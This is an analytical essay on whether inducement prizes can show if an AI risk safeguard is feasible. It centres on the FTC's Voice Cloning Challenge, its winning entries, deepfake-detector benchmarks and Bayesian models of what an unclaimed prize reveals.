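# Can inducement prizes reveal whether an AI risk mitigation is technically feasible?

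## What is an inducement prize, and how could one test an AI safeguard?

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. The British Parliament offered one in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea, and newspapers, businesses and wealthy individuals offered dozens in the early decades of aviation. Prizes then fell out of favor as patents and research grants took over, but returned in the 1990s. Since January 2011, every US federal agency has had broad authority to run them, as the economist Williams notes in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the research.

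In November 2023 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced a prize contest for safeguards against the misuse of AI voice cloning. A safeguard is a measure that reduces a risk from an AI system. Cloning software can make a near-identical copy of a voice from a short audio clip, according to Inside Global Tech's *FTC Announces Voice Cloning Challenge* (2023). The FTC worried about scammers who phone people in the voice of a relative or an employer and ask for money. The agency said in advance that if the contest produced no viable ideas, policymakers should consider restricting the technology.

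Sponsors normally offer an inducement prize because they want somebody to build something. Unusually, the FTC also proposed to treat a contest that produced no solution as evidence about what people can build.

### Prizes and their relatives

An inducement prize rewards meeting a goal set in advance. In 1996, the Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built craft that could carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. A team led by the aircraft designer Burt Rutan won it in 2004. Recognition prizes, such as the Nobel Prizes, instead honour past achievements that nobody specified beforehand.

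Grants and research contracts pay for effort. Economists call them push funding, because the money comes first, and call prizes pull funding, because the money comes only after a result. *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (Kalil, 2006) gives the example of NASA, which paid Lockheed Martin more than $900 million to build the X-33, a test vehicle for a reusable launcher. When problems with the fuel tanks ended the programme, nobody expected the company to return the money. But push funding has an advantage for learning about feasibility that Kalil does not discuss. NASA knew that a competent team had worked on the problem and where it got stuck, whereas a prize sponsor who receives no good entries may not know whether anyone competent tried.

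An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist or that nobody yet makes in quantity. In June 2009 a group of governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for developing countries, and four suppliers came forward. The sponsors of such a commitment pay per dose, and only if countries want the doses, whereas a prize is typically a lump sum. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) point out in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* that the vaccine already existed, so the scheme is evidence about expanding supply, not inducing an invention.

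In a bug bounty programme, a software company pays outsiders for each security flaw they report in its products, as Google has done since 2010. Such a programme usually has no single winner and no closing date.

Inducement prizes come in two forms, and the difference matters for the FTC's argument. Windham's *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* separates goal-oriented contests, which pay the first entrant to reach a fixed target, from best-entry contests, which pay the best entry received, even if it falls short of the sponsor's larger aim. The Loebner Prize, launched in 1990, combined the two. It offered $2,000 a year for the most human-seeming computer program entered, however poor, and $100,000 for the first whose answers nobody could tell from a person's. Only the larger sum had an award criterion in the strict sense, a written test that an entry must pass to earn the money.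 Only a contest with such a criterion can readily produce a null result, in which the contest closes without a passing entry.

The US prize statute, as published by GovInfo, similarly distinguishes "point solution" prizes, for a particular and well-defined problem, from "exposition" prizes, which bring a broad range of ideas to light. The FTC called its contest "exploratory" and invited products, policies and procedures, so it was much closer to an exposition prize.

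### When a prize suits a problem

Most of the advice on when to offer a prize comes from practitioners and policy writers, and it largely agrees on three conditions.

One reason to offer a prize is that the sponsor cannot tell who is best placed to solve the problem. If it can, it may as well fund that team directly. Kalil's example is the $25,000 that the hotel owner Raymond Orteig offered in 1919 for a nonstop flight between New York and Paris. The conventional wisdom was that the crossing needed a heavy aircraft with several engines and a large crew. Charles Lindbergh made the flight alone in a single-engine plane in 1927, so a grant committee that followed the conventional wisdom would probably have backed somebody else.

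The sponsor must also be able to write the goal down. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011) argue in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* that a sponsor who knows neither the objective nor the solution should give research grants, one who knows both should sign a procurement contract, and one who knows only the objective should offer a prize. In all three cases the sponsor takes on some of the innovator's risk. Fundamental research is mostly unsuited to prizes because nobody can specify a discovery before making it.

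Finally, success should be easy to check. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, gives the example of mathematical proofs, which are far easier to verify than to find, and warns that entrants will exploit a badly written winning condition by meeting its wording but not its purpose. By these conditions, Delaney rates hardware for verifying how data centres use their chips as the most promising target in AI safety, because a sponsor can specify a working device in technical detail, including its cost. Delaney is pessimistic about writing such a specification for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is misaligned, falls somewhere between the two. A sponsor might ask for a supervisor, built from a weak model on a fixed computing budget, that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with some minimum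 reliability.

A detector for cloned voices meets these standards fairly well. Nobody knows which laboratory or hobbyist will build the best one, a sponsor can state the goal as an error rate, and judges can measure that rate on recordings whose origin they know. It is less clear whether the error rate would stay as low against real fraudsters.

Sponsors are also advised to choose goals that look achievable, which is in tension with using prizes to test feasibility. The European Commission asks whether a goal is achievable within a reasonable time before choosing a prize, according to the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), and NASA looks for the "right level of difficulty". A sponsor who follows this advice already believes that somebody can reach the goal. So most well-chosen prizes have had goals that looked reachable, and their record may be a poor guide to what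 happens when a goal's feasibility is in real doubt.

Little data supports any of these conditions. Kudymowa and colleagues describe them as rules of thumb, and found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation, which examined agricultural competitions in England between 1839 and 1939. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes and so has an incentive to promote them, acknowledges that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking.

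### The FTC's inference

The FTC wrote in its announcement that if "viable ideas do not emerge", the result would be "a critical and early warning to policymakers", who should then consider "stricter limits on the use of this technology". It cited the difficulty of preventing harmful applications in the marketplace. The argument has four steps, and each raises its own question.

1. A sponsor offers a prize for protections against voice cloning. This counts as a search only if capable people take part, so the question is who enters prize contests and who stays away.
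2. No viable idea appears. Here one has to ask what the entries contained and whether the contest's design let judges recognise a viable idea. (In the event the FTC chose four winning submissions.)
3. So a safeguard is probably infeasible. That depends on how far a failure should change anyone's estimate, and on what unclaimed prizes of the past turned out to mean.
4. So policymakers should consider limits. Even someone who grants the third step can ask whether an unclaimed prize justifies restricting a technology.

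The FTC never wrote down the third step, but journalists did. Neowin's *Real or fake voice?* said that an absence of viable ideas would mean the technological challenge was harder than expected. Research on prizes only partly supports this natural reading. In the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, a committee of the National Academy of Engineering listed demonstrating a technology's feasibility, but not its infeasibility, among the things prizes might be good for.

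Brennan and colleagues do think that a sponsor can learn from a prize nobody wins, but what they think it learns is mainly a price. Failure suggests that the sum on offer was too small to draw out the necessary investment, while the near misses reveal the state of the art. Their model shows why. To be sure that an innovator takes on the sponsor's project, the prize P has to satisfy

P > V + C + Kσ²

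where V is the net return the innovator could get from the best alternative project, C is the expected cost of the work, σ² is the variance of that cost, and K measures how much the innovator dislikes risk. The model assumes that the innovator who delivers gets paid. A real contestant may deliver and still lose to a rival, which pushes the necessary sum higher.

A null result can therefore come from a large V as easily as from an impossible task. The FTC suggested that V was large when it observed, in the same announcement, that the private sector was "richly rewarding" the development of AI while technology to mitigate the harms lagged behind. An audio engineer who can earn far more by improving speech synthesis than by entering a contest will probably do so, whether or not a good detector is within reach. If the FTC was right about the market, better pay elsewhere could by itself have explained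 a shortage of entries.

### Five meanings of "feasible"

The third step is also ambiguous, because people use "feasible" for at least five different claims. Suppose a detector listens to a phone call and warns the person who picked up if the caller's voice is a clone. The FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) lists real-time detection as one of three places to intervene, along with prevention or authentication upstream and the evaluation of existing recordings. If detection during the call proved hopeless, the other two might still work.

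Someone may mean that the detector is *possible in principle*, which depends on whether cloned speech still differs from genuine speech after passing through a phone line. Genuine and cloned speech can be treated as two probability distributions over sounds. The total variation distance between them runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. The share of clones a detector catches, minus the share of genuine callers it wrongly flags, can never exceed this distance. If software copied a voice perfectly, the distance would be 0 and no detector working from sound alone could beat guessing. A contest cannot establish that the distance is 0, because entrants may fail to find a difference that exists.

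A second claim is that somebody has *shown it once*. For example, a team tests its detector on a few thousand recordings, some real and some from known cloning programs, and the detector sorts them well. Most goal-oriented prizes pay for something like this. Williams describes the Ansari X Prize as "a demonstration of feasibility" and contrasts it with prizes for products that people can use at scale. Windham makes the same point about Lindbergh, whose flight did not prove that carrying passengers or mail across the Atlantic would be profitable.

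*Deployable at acceptable cost* is a much harder standard to meet, and for a call detector the main drawback may be false alarms. Suppose that one call in 10,000 carries a cloned voice, and that the detector catches 95 per cent of clones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine callers, which would look excellent in a laboratory. In a million calls it would flag 95 clones and 9,999 real people. About 99 per cent of its warnings would be false, and most users would soon learn to ignore them. The detector must also run fast enough to interrupt a conversation, on phones people already own, without recording their calls in ways they would object to. Sponsors can test for some of this by tying payment to use. In 1992 a group of American utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator, and Whirlpool met the technical specification the next year. But most of the money depended on selling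 250,000 units by 1997, and Whirlpool sold too few.

Another property is *robustness against people trying to defeat the safeguard*. No one was trying to stop Lindbergh from crossing the Atlantic. A fraudster, however, can get hold of a popular detector, run cloned speech through it, and adjust the sound until the warning stops, or switch to a cloning program that the detector's makers have never seen. A score on a fixed set of recordings doesn't measure robustness to either tactic. To measure it, a sponsor has to let attackers work on the winning entry, and probably has to keep doing so as cloning improves.

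The last claim is that the detector will be *available by a given date*. A detector can be possible long before anyone builds one. The Wolfskehl Prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem opened in 1908, and Andrew Wiles collected it in 1997, although the theorem had been provable all along. Voice cloning is already on sale, and a detector that arrives in ten years won't help the people scammers call before then.

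If a contest requires a detector that is cheap, robust and ready within a year, and nobody wins, the result shows only that no entrant met all three requirements together. The sponsor cannot tell which requirement was too hard. For some decisions this may not matter much. An official deciding whether to restrict voice cloning next year mostly needs to know whether a working protection will exist then. But the right policy differs depending on whether detectors are impossible or nobody paid enough to have one ready. In the second case, a bigger prize or a grant might produce the safeguard, and a restriction might only need to last until it did.

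## What did the FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge show?

The FTC announced its Voice Cloning Challenge on 16 November 2023 and accepted entries from 2 to 12 January 2024. An entrant who started on the first day had eight weeks, including the winter holidays. The agency offered a total of $35,000 and honoured four entries. It never tested them against one another or against anyone trying to defeat them, so the contest revealed much less about feasibility than the FTC's warning had implied.

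### A contest judged on paper

An entry consisted of a one-page abstract, an explanation of up to ten pages and an optional video of up to five minutes. Entrants could attach source code, but the FTC did not ask for a prototype, and it told judges to score a still "conceptual" idea on its potential. It wanted to see the results of any tests entrants had run themselves. But it set no common test, such as having every detector sort the same recordings, so the scores could not establish whether a detector worked or was better than another.

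An internal panel first cut the field to at most 20 finalists after seeing only the abstracts and videos. An entry whose merits took ten pages to explain could therefore be eliminated before anyone read those pages. Three outside judges then assessed the full explanations: the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the security specialist Beau Woods, and Britt Paris, who studies information infrastructure at Rutgers. They could give up to 50 points for how well an idea worked and how easy it was to deploy, 20 for putting the burden on companies rather than consumers, and 30 for resilience as cloning improves. These criteria are sensible for a consumer protection agency, but they mix technical merit with policy preference. An excellent detector that left all the work to consumers could lose to a mediocre one that phone companies would run.

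The judging rules would have made a failed contest hard to interpret. To be eligible for a prize, an entry needed a score above zero in each of the three categories. In whole points, that meant 3 out of 100, which almost any coherent proposal would get. But the FTC could also withhold any prize if it decided, "in its sole discretion", that no entry adequately met the contest's goals, and it could do so without pointing to any technical shortfall. If it had announced that no viable idea had emerged, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the entries were bad or the agency was hard to please.

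The FTC also narrowed the search by excluding anything already public on 16 November 2023, unless the entrant had added significant new functions, features or changes. This rule is reasonable for a sponsor who wants to pay for new work, but less suited to finding out whether a protection exists, because the best detector might already have been on sale.

Organisations with ten or more staff could win only a Recognition Award, which carried no money. Under the federal prize statute, individuals had to be US citizens or permanent residents, and organisations had to have their main place of business in the US. Teams in Germany and Hong Kong have since produced some of the more informative research on cloned speech, but teams like these could not have entered. American academics could enter, but they could use federal grant money for an entry only if the grant's terms allowed it.

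When the FTC announced the winners, it did not say how many entries it had received. Its chair, Lina Khan, mentioned "dozens of submissions" at a meeting the following month (*Open Commission Meeting* transcript, 2024). That is a respectable response to $35,000 in prize money, but it does not show how many entries contained serious technical work.

The FTC had planned a top prize of $25,000, a second prize of $4,000 and up to three prizes of $2,000. According to the *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), the judges instead picked four "coequal" winners. The three eligible for money split it equally, receiving about $11,700 each.

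### Four ideas and what became of them

OmniSpeech, a small company in Maryland, won with AI Detect, software that detects subtle differences between natural and synthetic speech. Such detectors normally learn from examples of fakes, so they may miss speech from a new cloning program that leaves different traces. OmniSpeech says it avoids this problem by training its model on the general characteristics of human speech and flagging whatever departs from them.

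OmniSpeech released AI Detect as an app for Zoom meetings in early 2026. A user clicks a button, and the app marks each voice green for probably human, red for fake or yellow for uncertain. The University of Maryland's *OmniSpeech Launches Real-Time Voice Deepfake Detection* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the app catches fakes from previously unseen generators, but gives no error rates. The grandparent scams that worried the FTC arrive by phone, and at launch OmniSpeech was still planning a version for Zoom's phone service. Biometric Update's *OmniSpeech targets voice deepfake detection market with Zoom integration* reported that the company was also still looking for seed funding.

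Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), proposed a tool called DeFake that protects voice recordings before a scammer gets them. It adds small distortions to a clip. People can't hear them, but a cloning program that learns from the clip produces a voice that sounds like somebody else's. The project builds on Zhang's earlier research, according to WashU, and he had a working prototype when he entered.

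An attacker can try to filter the distortions out. Zhang had tested two removal techniques, and acknowledged in the abstract of *DeFake* that stronger filtering can break the protection. He argued that the same filtering would damage the audio too badly for cloning. But *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested distortions of this kind and found that determined attackers can weaken them and clone the voice anyway.

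Better distortions would still leave two other problems. They would not protect recordings that people have already posted. The distortion in a new clip is also fixed when the clip is posted, so attackers can wait for better tools.

OriginStory, from a team led by Visar Berisha of Arizona State University, tries to certify genuine speech rather than detect fakes. While a microphone records the voice, sensors pick up the movements and vibrations of the speaker's throat and mouth. If the two match, the device embeds a mark in the audio stream that the listener's device can check. Berisha argues that detectors struggle because voice generators improve faster than anyone can deploy countermeasures, whereas OriginStory relies on physical signals that software does not produce.

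When the FTC announced the winners, it described sensors already built into many devices, but the prototype Berisha describes in Arizona State University's *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI* is a standalone unit that combines a microphone with a radar sensor and pairs with programs such as Zoom. The team built its algorithms on data from about 100 people, and Berisha reports strong performance in controlled settings. The team is still working to make the system smaller and fast enough for live use.

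I expect adoption to be the harder problem for any safeguard that marks what is genuine. Until most phones have the sensors, nearly all honest calls will lack the mark too, so listeners will be able to infer very little from its absence. The mark also certifies only that the speaker is human and doesn't identify them.

Pindrop, a security company too large to qualify for prize money, received the Recognition Award for a detector that examines calls in two-second chunks and flags those that may be fake. Of the four, it has gone furthest commercially. In November 2025 Pindrop made its detector for meetings generally available on Zoom, Webex and Microsoft Teams, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop makes Pulse for Meetings deepfake detection tool generally available*, and in March 2026 Zoom added the company's tools to its customer service platform. These buyers are businesses, so a retired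 person with an ordinary phone gets the same protection only if a bank or phone company provides it.

The prize probably deserves little credit for either commercial product. OmniSpeech had existed since 2014, and Pindrop competed for no money at all.

### How well detectors cope with new voices

Two of the four winning ideas were detectors, and the contest did not establish how well they would work against unfamiliar cloning programs. In research published since then, performance on this task has varied widely depending on the detector and the test.

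Free detectors have mostly done badly. One widely used test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, consists of fakes that circulated online during 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on this test, and that no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5, so a nearly perfect detector that loses half its AUC does about as well as guessing. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that the test also lacks fakes from the latest speech generators of 2024 and 2025.

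A more controlled experiment shows how the failure happens. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained a detector on Mandarin speech from three cloning programs. Its equal error rate is the error rate when the detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. That rate was 0.83 per cent on new speakers cloned by the same three programs and 24.84 per cent on eight speech generators not in the training data.

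The second test had only 326 clips, mostly from closed or demonstration-only systems, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The detector was also trained on clips from only three programs, and a company with more data should do better. The same experiment gives slight evidence that more varied training data helps. Background noise raised the error rate to 16.24 per cent, but it fell to 2.55 per cent after the researchers added realistic noise to the training data.

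Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, covered far more generators. They collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on genuine clips and on fakes from 138 systems, and ran a detector on the same material. The detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time. It did worse on two families of generator: it caught 83.7 per cent of fakes from models that produce speech piece by piece, as a chatbot produces text, and 84.7 per cent from diffusion models, which turn noise into speech gradually. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic voices and detectors.)

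People correctly identified 71.2 per cent of the fakes, about the same as in a similar study in 2021. But they recognised only 64.1 per cent of the genuine clips, down from 72.7 per cent. Listeners have apparently become more suspicious of real voices, and a detector that often raises false alarms could add to that suspicion.

The best results come from a leaderboard run by Podonos. *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* explains that the company built its own test because the usual academic benchmark predates modern cloning tools. The test has 4,524 short English clips, half genuine and half from about 25 speech generators, and Podonos keeps the answers secret. In May 2026 the leading detector got 98.05 per cent right. By 29 October the leader had reached 99.93 per cent, or three errors, and the number of systems scoring at least 95 per cent had grown from two to 13. Selvarajan,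 Verma and Singh, who work for the company that came first, report these figures in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026).

| System or group, October 2026 | Accuracy | Genuine clips wrongly flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend (best) | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% |
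| Nine of the 11 downloadable models | 47.63–62.89% | varies | varies |

A buyer who picked a commercial detector at random could thus get one that was nearly perfect or barely usable. OmniSpeech is not on the list.

The top scores may not carry over to phone calls. The genuine clips come from three public speech datasets that researchers use widely, so a detector may partly be recognising familiar recordings. Most vendors ran their own models and submitted the predictions, and each could see its result before deciding whether to publish it. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that imitate landline and mobile calls but has released no results for them. Neural Defend reports at least 99.69 per cent accuracy under simulated telephone conditions on another public test. Neither test includes fraudsters who adapt to the detector.

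Even if these figures are accurate, false alarms remain a problem. If one call in 10,000 again carries a cloned voice, a detector with Pindrop's rates would catch 96 of the 100 clones in a million calls and flag about 62,000 genuine callers. One with Neural Defend's rates would catch practically all the clones and flag about 1,000 genuine callers, so roughly ten in every eleven warnings would still be false. A bank could perhaps handle these false alarms by calling customers back, but such a warning would be a poor reason for someone to hang up on a caller who sounds like their grandchild.

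Detection on clean recordings has nevertheless improved rapidly since the contest closed. The lowest error rate on the Podonos test fell by more than 90% between May and October 2026. If the FTC had concluded in April 2024 that detecting cloned voices was infeasible, it would already need to revise that conclusion, at least for clean recordings.

### Win or null result?

The FTC announced the winners on 8 April 2024, praised "exciting ideas with great potential" and wrote that there was "still no silver bullet". That July it submitted a comment to the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, which had asked what other agencies were doing about AI and unwanted calls. The FTC credited the winners with demonstrating technology's potential to reduce the risks, and again said that no single solution existed. It did not repeat the warning about stricter limits.

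The contest succeeded by the wording of that warning, since ideas emerged, judges thought them worth rewarding, and the FTC withheld no prizes. But the agency had never defined "viable", and it could have called the same four entries a null result, because none had been shown to protect someone answering an ordinary phone against a scammer who knew about the safeguard. I think the Challenge succeeded at collecting ideas but did not test whether they were feasible.

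Commissioner Andrew Ferguson called the Challenge's outcome a reminder of America's tradition of innovating "its way out of problems", whereas the staff who presented the winners stressed that no single solution had emerged. In her concurring statement, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak (2024) described the Challenge as an example of the agency's work "at its best". She added that she supported the July comment but not every rule and enforcement action it mentioned, and that she would call for a more measured approach where she thought the agency was overstepping.

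The outcome seems to have made little difference to regulation. The FTC's rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies took effect on 1 April 2024, a week before the agency named the winners. By then it had also proposed extending the rule to cover impersonating individuals and supplying scammers with the means of impersonation. When it announced the winners, the agency cited the lack of a single solution as a reason to pursue such measures alongside the contest. A null result would have supported the same policy, and the agency would probably have argued for it more strongly.

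These measures target fraud, and only the proposal about suppliers comes close to limiting cloning technology itself. It would have covered companies with "reason to know" that somebody would use their product for unlawful impersonation. At the May 2024 meeting, Berin Szoka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, objected that this describes every developer of generative AI, because the scams are so well publicised, and that only the largest companies could afford to vet their customers as banks do. He wanted developers to be liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that a particular customer will break the rule.

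Müller and Choong cite a $25 million theft in which a finance worker joined a video call with a fake chief financial officer, and Hong and colleagues cite voice-cloning scams that took more than $200,000 from elderly people. Individual cases like these give a sense of how large the losses can be, but they can't show whether detectors have reduced the fraud. In August 2025, sixteen months after the FTC named its winners, the advocacy group Consumer Reports urged the agency and lawmakers to investigate voice-cloning companies with inadequate guardrails, according to Biometric Update's *Voice cloning tools give rise to cacophony of impersonation fraud*. Consumer Reports policy analyst Grace Gedye said the scams were becoming harder to detect.

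## How far should a win or a failure change our estimate of feasibility?

The FTC's contest ended with four awards and could have ended with none. To judge what either outcome reveals, we need to compare how likely it would be if the safeguard were feasible with how likely it would be if it weren't. If the safeguard is a detector for cloned voices, it would count as feasible if a competent team could, with enough work, build one that protects people on ordinary phone calls.

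### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Start with the odds that a claim is true. Then multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. With F for "feasible" and R for the contest's result,

P(F | R) / P(not F | R) = [P(F) / P(not F)] × [P(R | F) / P(R | not F)]

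where P(F | R) means the probability of F given R. A result that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing.

In a contest that nearly always pays, the judges might make an award with probability 0.98 if a detector is feasible and 0.90 if it is not, because good and hopeless proposals look much alike on paper. Suppose an official initially puts the probability that the detector is feasible at 0.50 (odds of 1 to 1). A win multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.90, or 1.09, and raises the official's estimate to 0.52. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, and lowers the estimate to 0.17.

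The FTC's contest was probably close to this, so its four awards are weak evidence that a working detector is feasible. A failure may not have been the strong warning that the agency described either, because its strength as evidence depends on the ratio of two small probabilities that nobody can estimate well: the chance of no award if a detector is feasible (0.02) and the chance if it isn't (0.10). If a feasible detector would have led to an award with probability 0.95 instead of 0.98, a failure would lower the estimate only to 0.33. A modest chance that the right engineers never heard of the contest, or that the agency judged entries too strictly, is enough to reduce the probability of an award by that much.

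False wins make both a win and a failure less informative. If the judges in the example never paid when a detector was infeasible, a win would show that the detector was feasible, and a failure would cut the estimate to 0.02. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) generalizes this to a researcher who works period by period and may succeed even if the project is of the bad type. Each silent period multiplies the odds that the project is good by the same constant, which is the probability of silence for a good project divided by the probability of silence for a bad one. If that constant is close to 1, even a long silence changes the odds little.

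### How much work has to fail

A failure after one student's spare weekends is weaker evidence that a mitigation is infeasible than a failure after years of work by fifty engineers. Economists usually capture this with a model called the exponential bandit. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) established the standard version, in which each player divides time between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one. The risky option is either good and pays out at random moments, or bad and never pays. The paper's examples are health authorities trying a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site. The longer the risky option pays nothing, the less likely the players think it is to be good.

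For a prize contest, let p be the probability of feasibility before the contest, E the search effort in person-months, and λ the rate at which a person-month of work produces a success if the detector is feasible. A λ of 0.01 means that a solvable problem takes 100 person-months on average. Assume also that the judges make no mistakes. If the detector is infeasible, the search is then certain to fail. If it is feasible, the search still fails with probability e^(−λE). By Bayes' rule,

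estimate after failure = p·e^(−λE) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λE))

| λE | Person-months if λ = 0.01 | Chance of missing a feasible detector | Estimate after failure, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 0.475 |
| 1 | 100 | 37% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 300 | 5% | 0.05 |

The FTC's chair spoke of dozens of submissions. If there were 40, each representing half a person-month of new work, and λ = 0.01, the failure of all 40 would have lowered an estimate of feasibility from 0.50 to 0.45. If the problem were ten times easier (λ = 0.1), the same failure would have lowered it to 0.12. A contest with no winner would therefore have greatly lowered the estimate only for someone who had expected a detector to be easy to build.

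In this model, the speed of the work makes no difference. Keller and colleagues prove that the total effort depends only on the beliefs at which the search starts and stops, so ten people working for ten months count the same as a hundred working for one. That is a strong assumption for research, where people build on what they learned earlier, so a short contest with many entrants may well produce less than its person-months suggest.

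### Why entrants give up

A sponsor doesn't choose E. It chooses a prize, W, and entrants decide how long to work for it. An entrant who puts in one more person-month bears a cost c, which includes whatever that person could have earned elsewhere, and wins the prize with a probability of about pλ. The work is worthwhile as long as pλW is greater than c. But each failed month lowers p, and eventually the entrant stops, at

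p = c / (λW)

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, derive exactly this rule for a contest in which the first entrant to succeed takes the whole prize and everyone hears of a success at once. If everybody starts from the same estimate, a null result in such a contest cannot push it below c/(λW). Their results also give the total effort that entrants spend before they stop:

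E = (1/λ) × ln[ (p / (1 − p)) × (λW/c − 1) ]

Suppose that a person-month costs $15,000, λ is 0.01 and p starts at 0.5.

| Prize | Person-months before entrants give up | Estimate after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $10 million | 173 | 0.15 |
| $100 million | 418 | 0.015 |

On these figures, a prize below $3 million is not enough on its own to motivate any work. Larger prizes have diminishing returns, and the $100 million prize buys only 2.4 times as much work as the $10 million one. Entrants with better alternatives stop much sooner. If a person-month costs $40,000, which is plausible for engineers AI companies want to hire, the $10 million prize buys about 41 person-months, and a null result leaves the feasibility estimate at 0.40.

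Someone whose time is worth $15,000 a month and who works purely for money would try for the FTC's top prize of $25,000 only if they expected to solve the problem in less than about seven weeks. Dozens of people entered anyway. Some, like Ning Zhang, had presumably done most of the work already, and others, like Pindrop, must have wanted recognition. Halac and colleagues account for the value of recognition by letting the prize include publicity, but a sponsor then can't infer the search effort from the amount of prize money.

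The number of entrants doesn't affect the total work done before they give up. More entrants get through the work faster, but each one also sees more rivals fail and loses hope sooner, and the two effects cancel. The total also stays the same if entrants find each extra hour of work in a month more burdensome than the last, because they spread the work over a longer period.

A deadline can end entrants' search for a solution before they would have given up. Fitting 173 person-months of work into the eight weeks the FTC allowed would have required more than 90 people working full time.

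Halac and colleagues assume that entrants are equally able, don't mind risk and share the sponsor's initial estimate of feasibility. Entrants who dislike risk will stop sooner. Overconfident ones will go on longer, which makes their failure more informative. Suppose the entrants start at 0.8 and the sponsor at 0.5. With a $10 million prize, the entrants put in 312 person-months of work before their estimate falls to 0.15 and they stop. The same failure lowers the sponsor's estimate to 0.04. The stopping rule limits how far the entrants' estimate can fall, but a sponsor who started with a lower estimate can end up below that limit.

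People do seem to try for longer than the rule predicts. Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested the theory on 56 volunteers, most of them undergraduates. A participant could draw a poker chip from a bag, and a green chip won $40 or a share of it. Declining a draw earned $6. There was a 20 per cent chance that the bag held no green chips at all, which stood for an infeasible goal. When only one chip in 20 was green in a good bag, a draw was worth at most $1.60 on average, yet about two thirds of participants entered. Part of this may be inertia, because the forms assumed that everyone would draw, and participants had to go back and cross out the contests they wanted to leave. It is also far easier to gamble $6 on a chip than to spend a year on a detector. The experiment is a reason to treat the stopping rule as approximate, but no guide to how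 long engineers persist. (Who enters real contests is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The calculations so far assume that everyone knows λ. For a new safeguard nobody does, and this makes a null result much less informative.

Suppose that, if a detector is feasible, λ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.001, so a solution takes either 100 or 1,000 person-months on average. After the same 173 person-months of failure, the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.34 instead of 0.15. The probability that a detector is feasible and easier to find drops from 0.25 to 0.06, while the probability that it is feasible but hard rises slightly, from 0.25 to 0.28. A one in three chance of eventual success might still justify a longer research programme.

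Entrants who share this uncertainty will stop before 173 person-months, because each failure makes them doubt that the goal is feasible and also suspect that it is hard. With a $10 million prize and the same monthly cost, they give up after about 90 person-months, and the null result leaves the estimate at 0.40.

In practice, the uncertainty may span much more than a factor of ten. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, from the Global Priorities Project, assumes that a problem is solved once the total work on it reaches some threshold. It suggests estimating a plausible range for the threshold and treating each tenfold step within that range as equally likely to contain it. Cotton-Barratt concludes from this in *Areas of endeavour* that the expected benefits of research often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it.

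Under the same assumption, it takes a very large amount of failed work to become confident that a goal is infeasible. Suppose that a feasible detector needs between 10 and 100,000 person-months of work, and that we start with a 0.50 probability that the detector is feasible. That probability falls to 0.43 after 100 person-months without success, 0.33 after 1,000, and 0.20 after 10,000, which is more than 800 years of one person's work. This range may be too wide for voice detection, a field with many working products, but it seems more reasonable for safeguards that nobody has yet built in any form.

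Uncertainty about effort has the same effect, because only the product λE enters the formula. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) observes that in many searches successes are public and failures private. A sponsor sees the entries but usually not the abandoned projects. If λ is 0.01 and the sponsor thinks it equally likely that people spent 10 or 300 person-months, a null result should lower an estimate from 0.50 to 0.32. A sponsor who used the average, 155, would get 0.18, which is too pessimistic.

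### Attempts that fail together

Adding up person-months also assumes each one is an independent chance to succeed, but ten teams that train detectors on known fakes may all fail on the same unfamiliar cloning programs.

Suppose we initially put the probability that a detector is feasible at 0.50. Suppose also that, if one is feasible, any given approach has a 0.5 chance of being workable, and a team using a workable approach has a 0.3 chance of success. If ten teams try ten unrelated approaches and all fail, our estimate should fall to 0.16. If all ten use the same approach and fail, it should fall only to 0.34. More failures with that approach could not push the estimate below one third, because the approach itself may be unworkable even if a detector is feasible.

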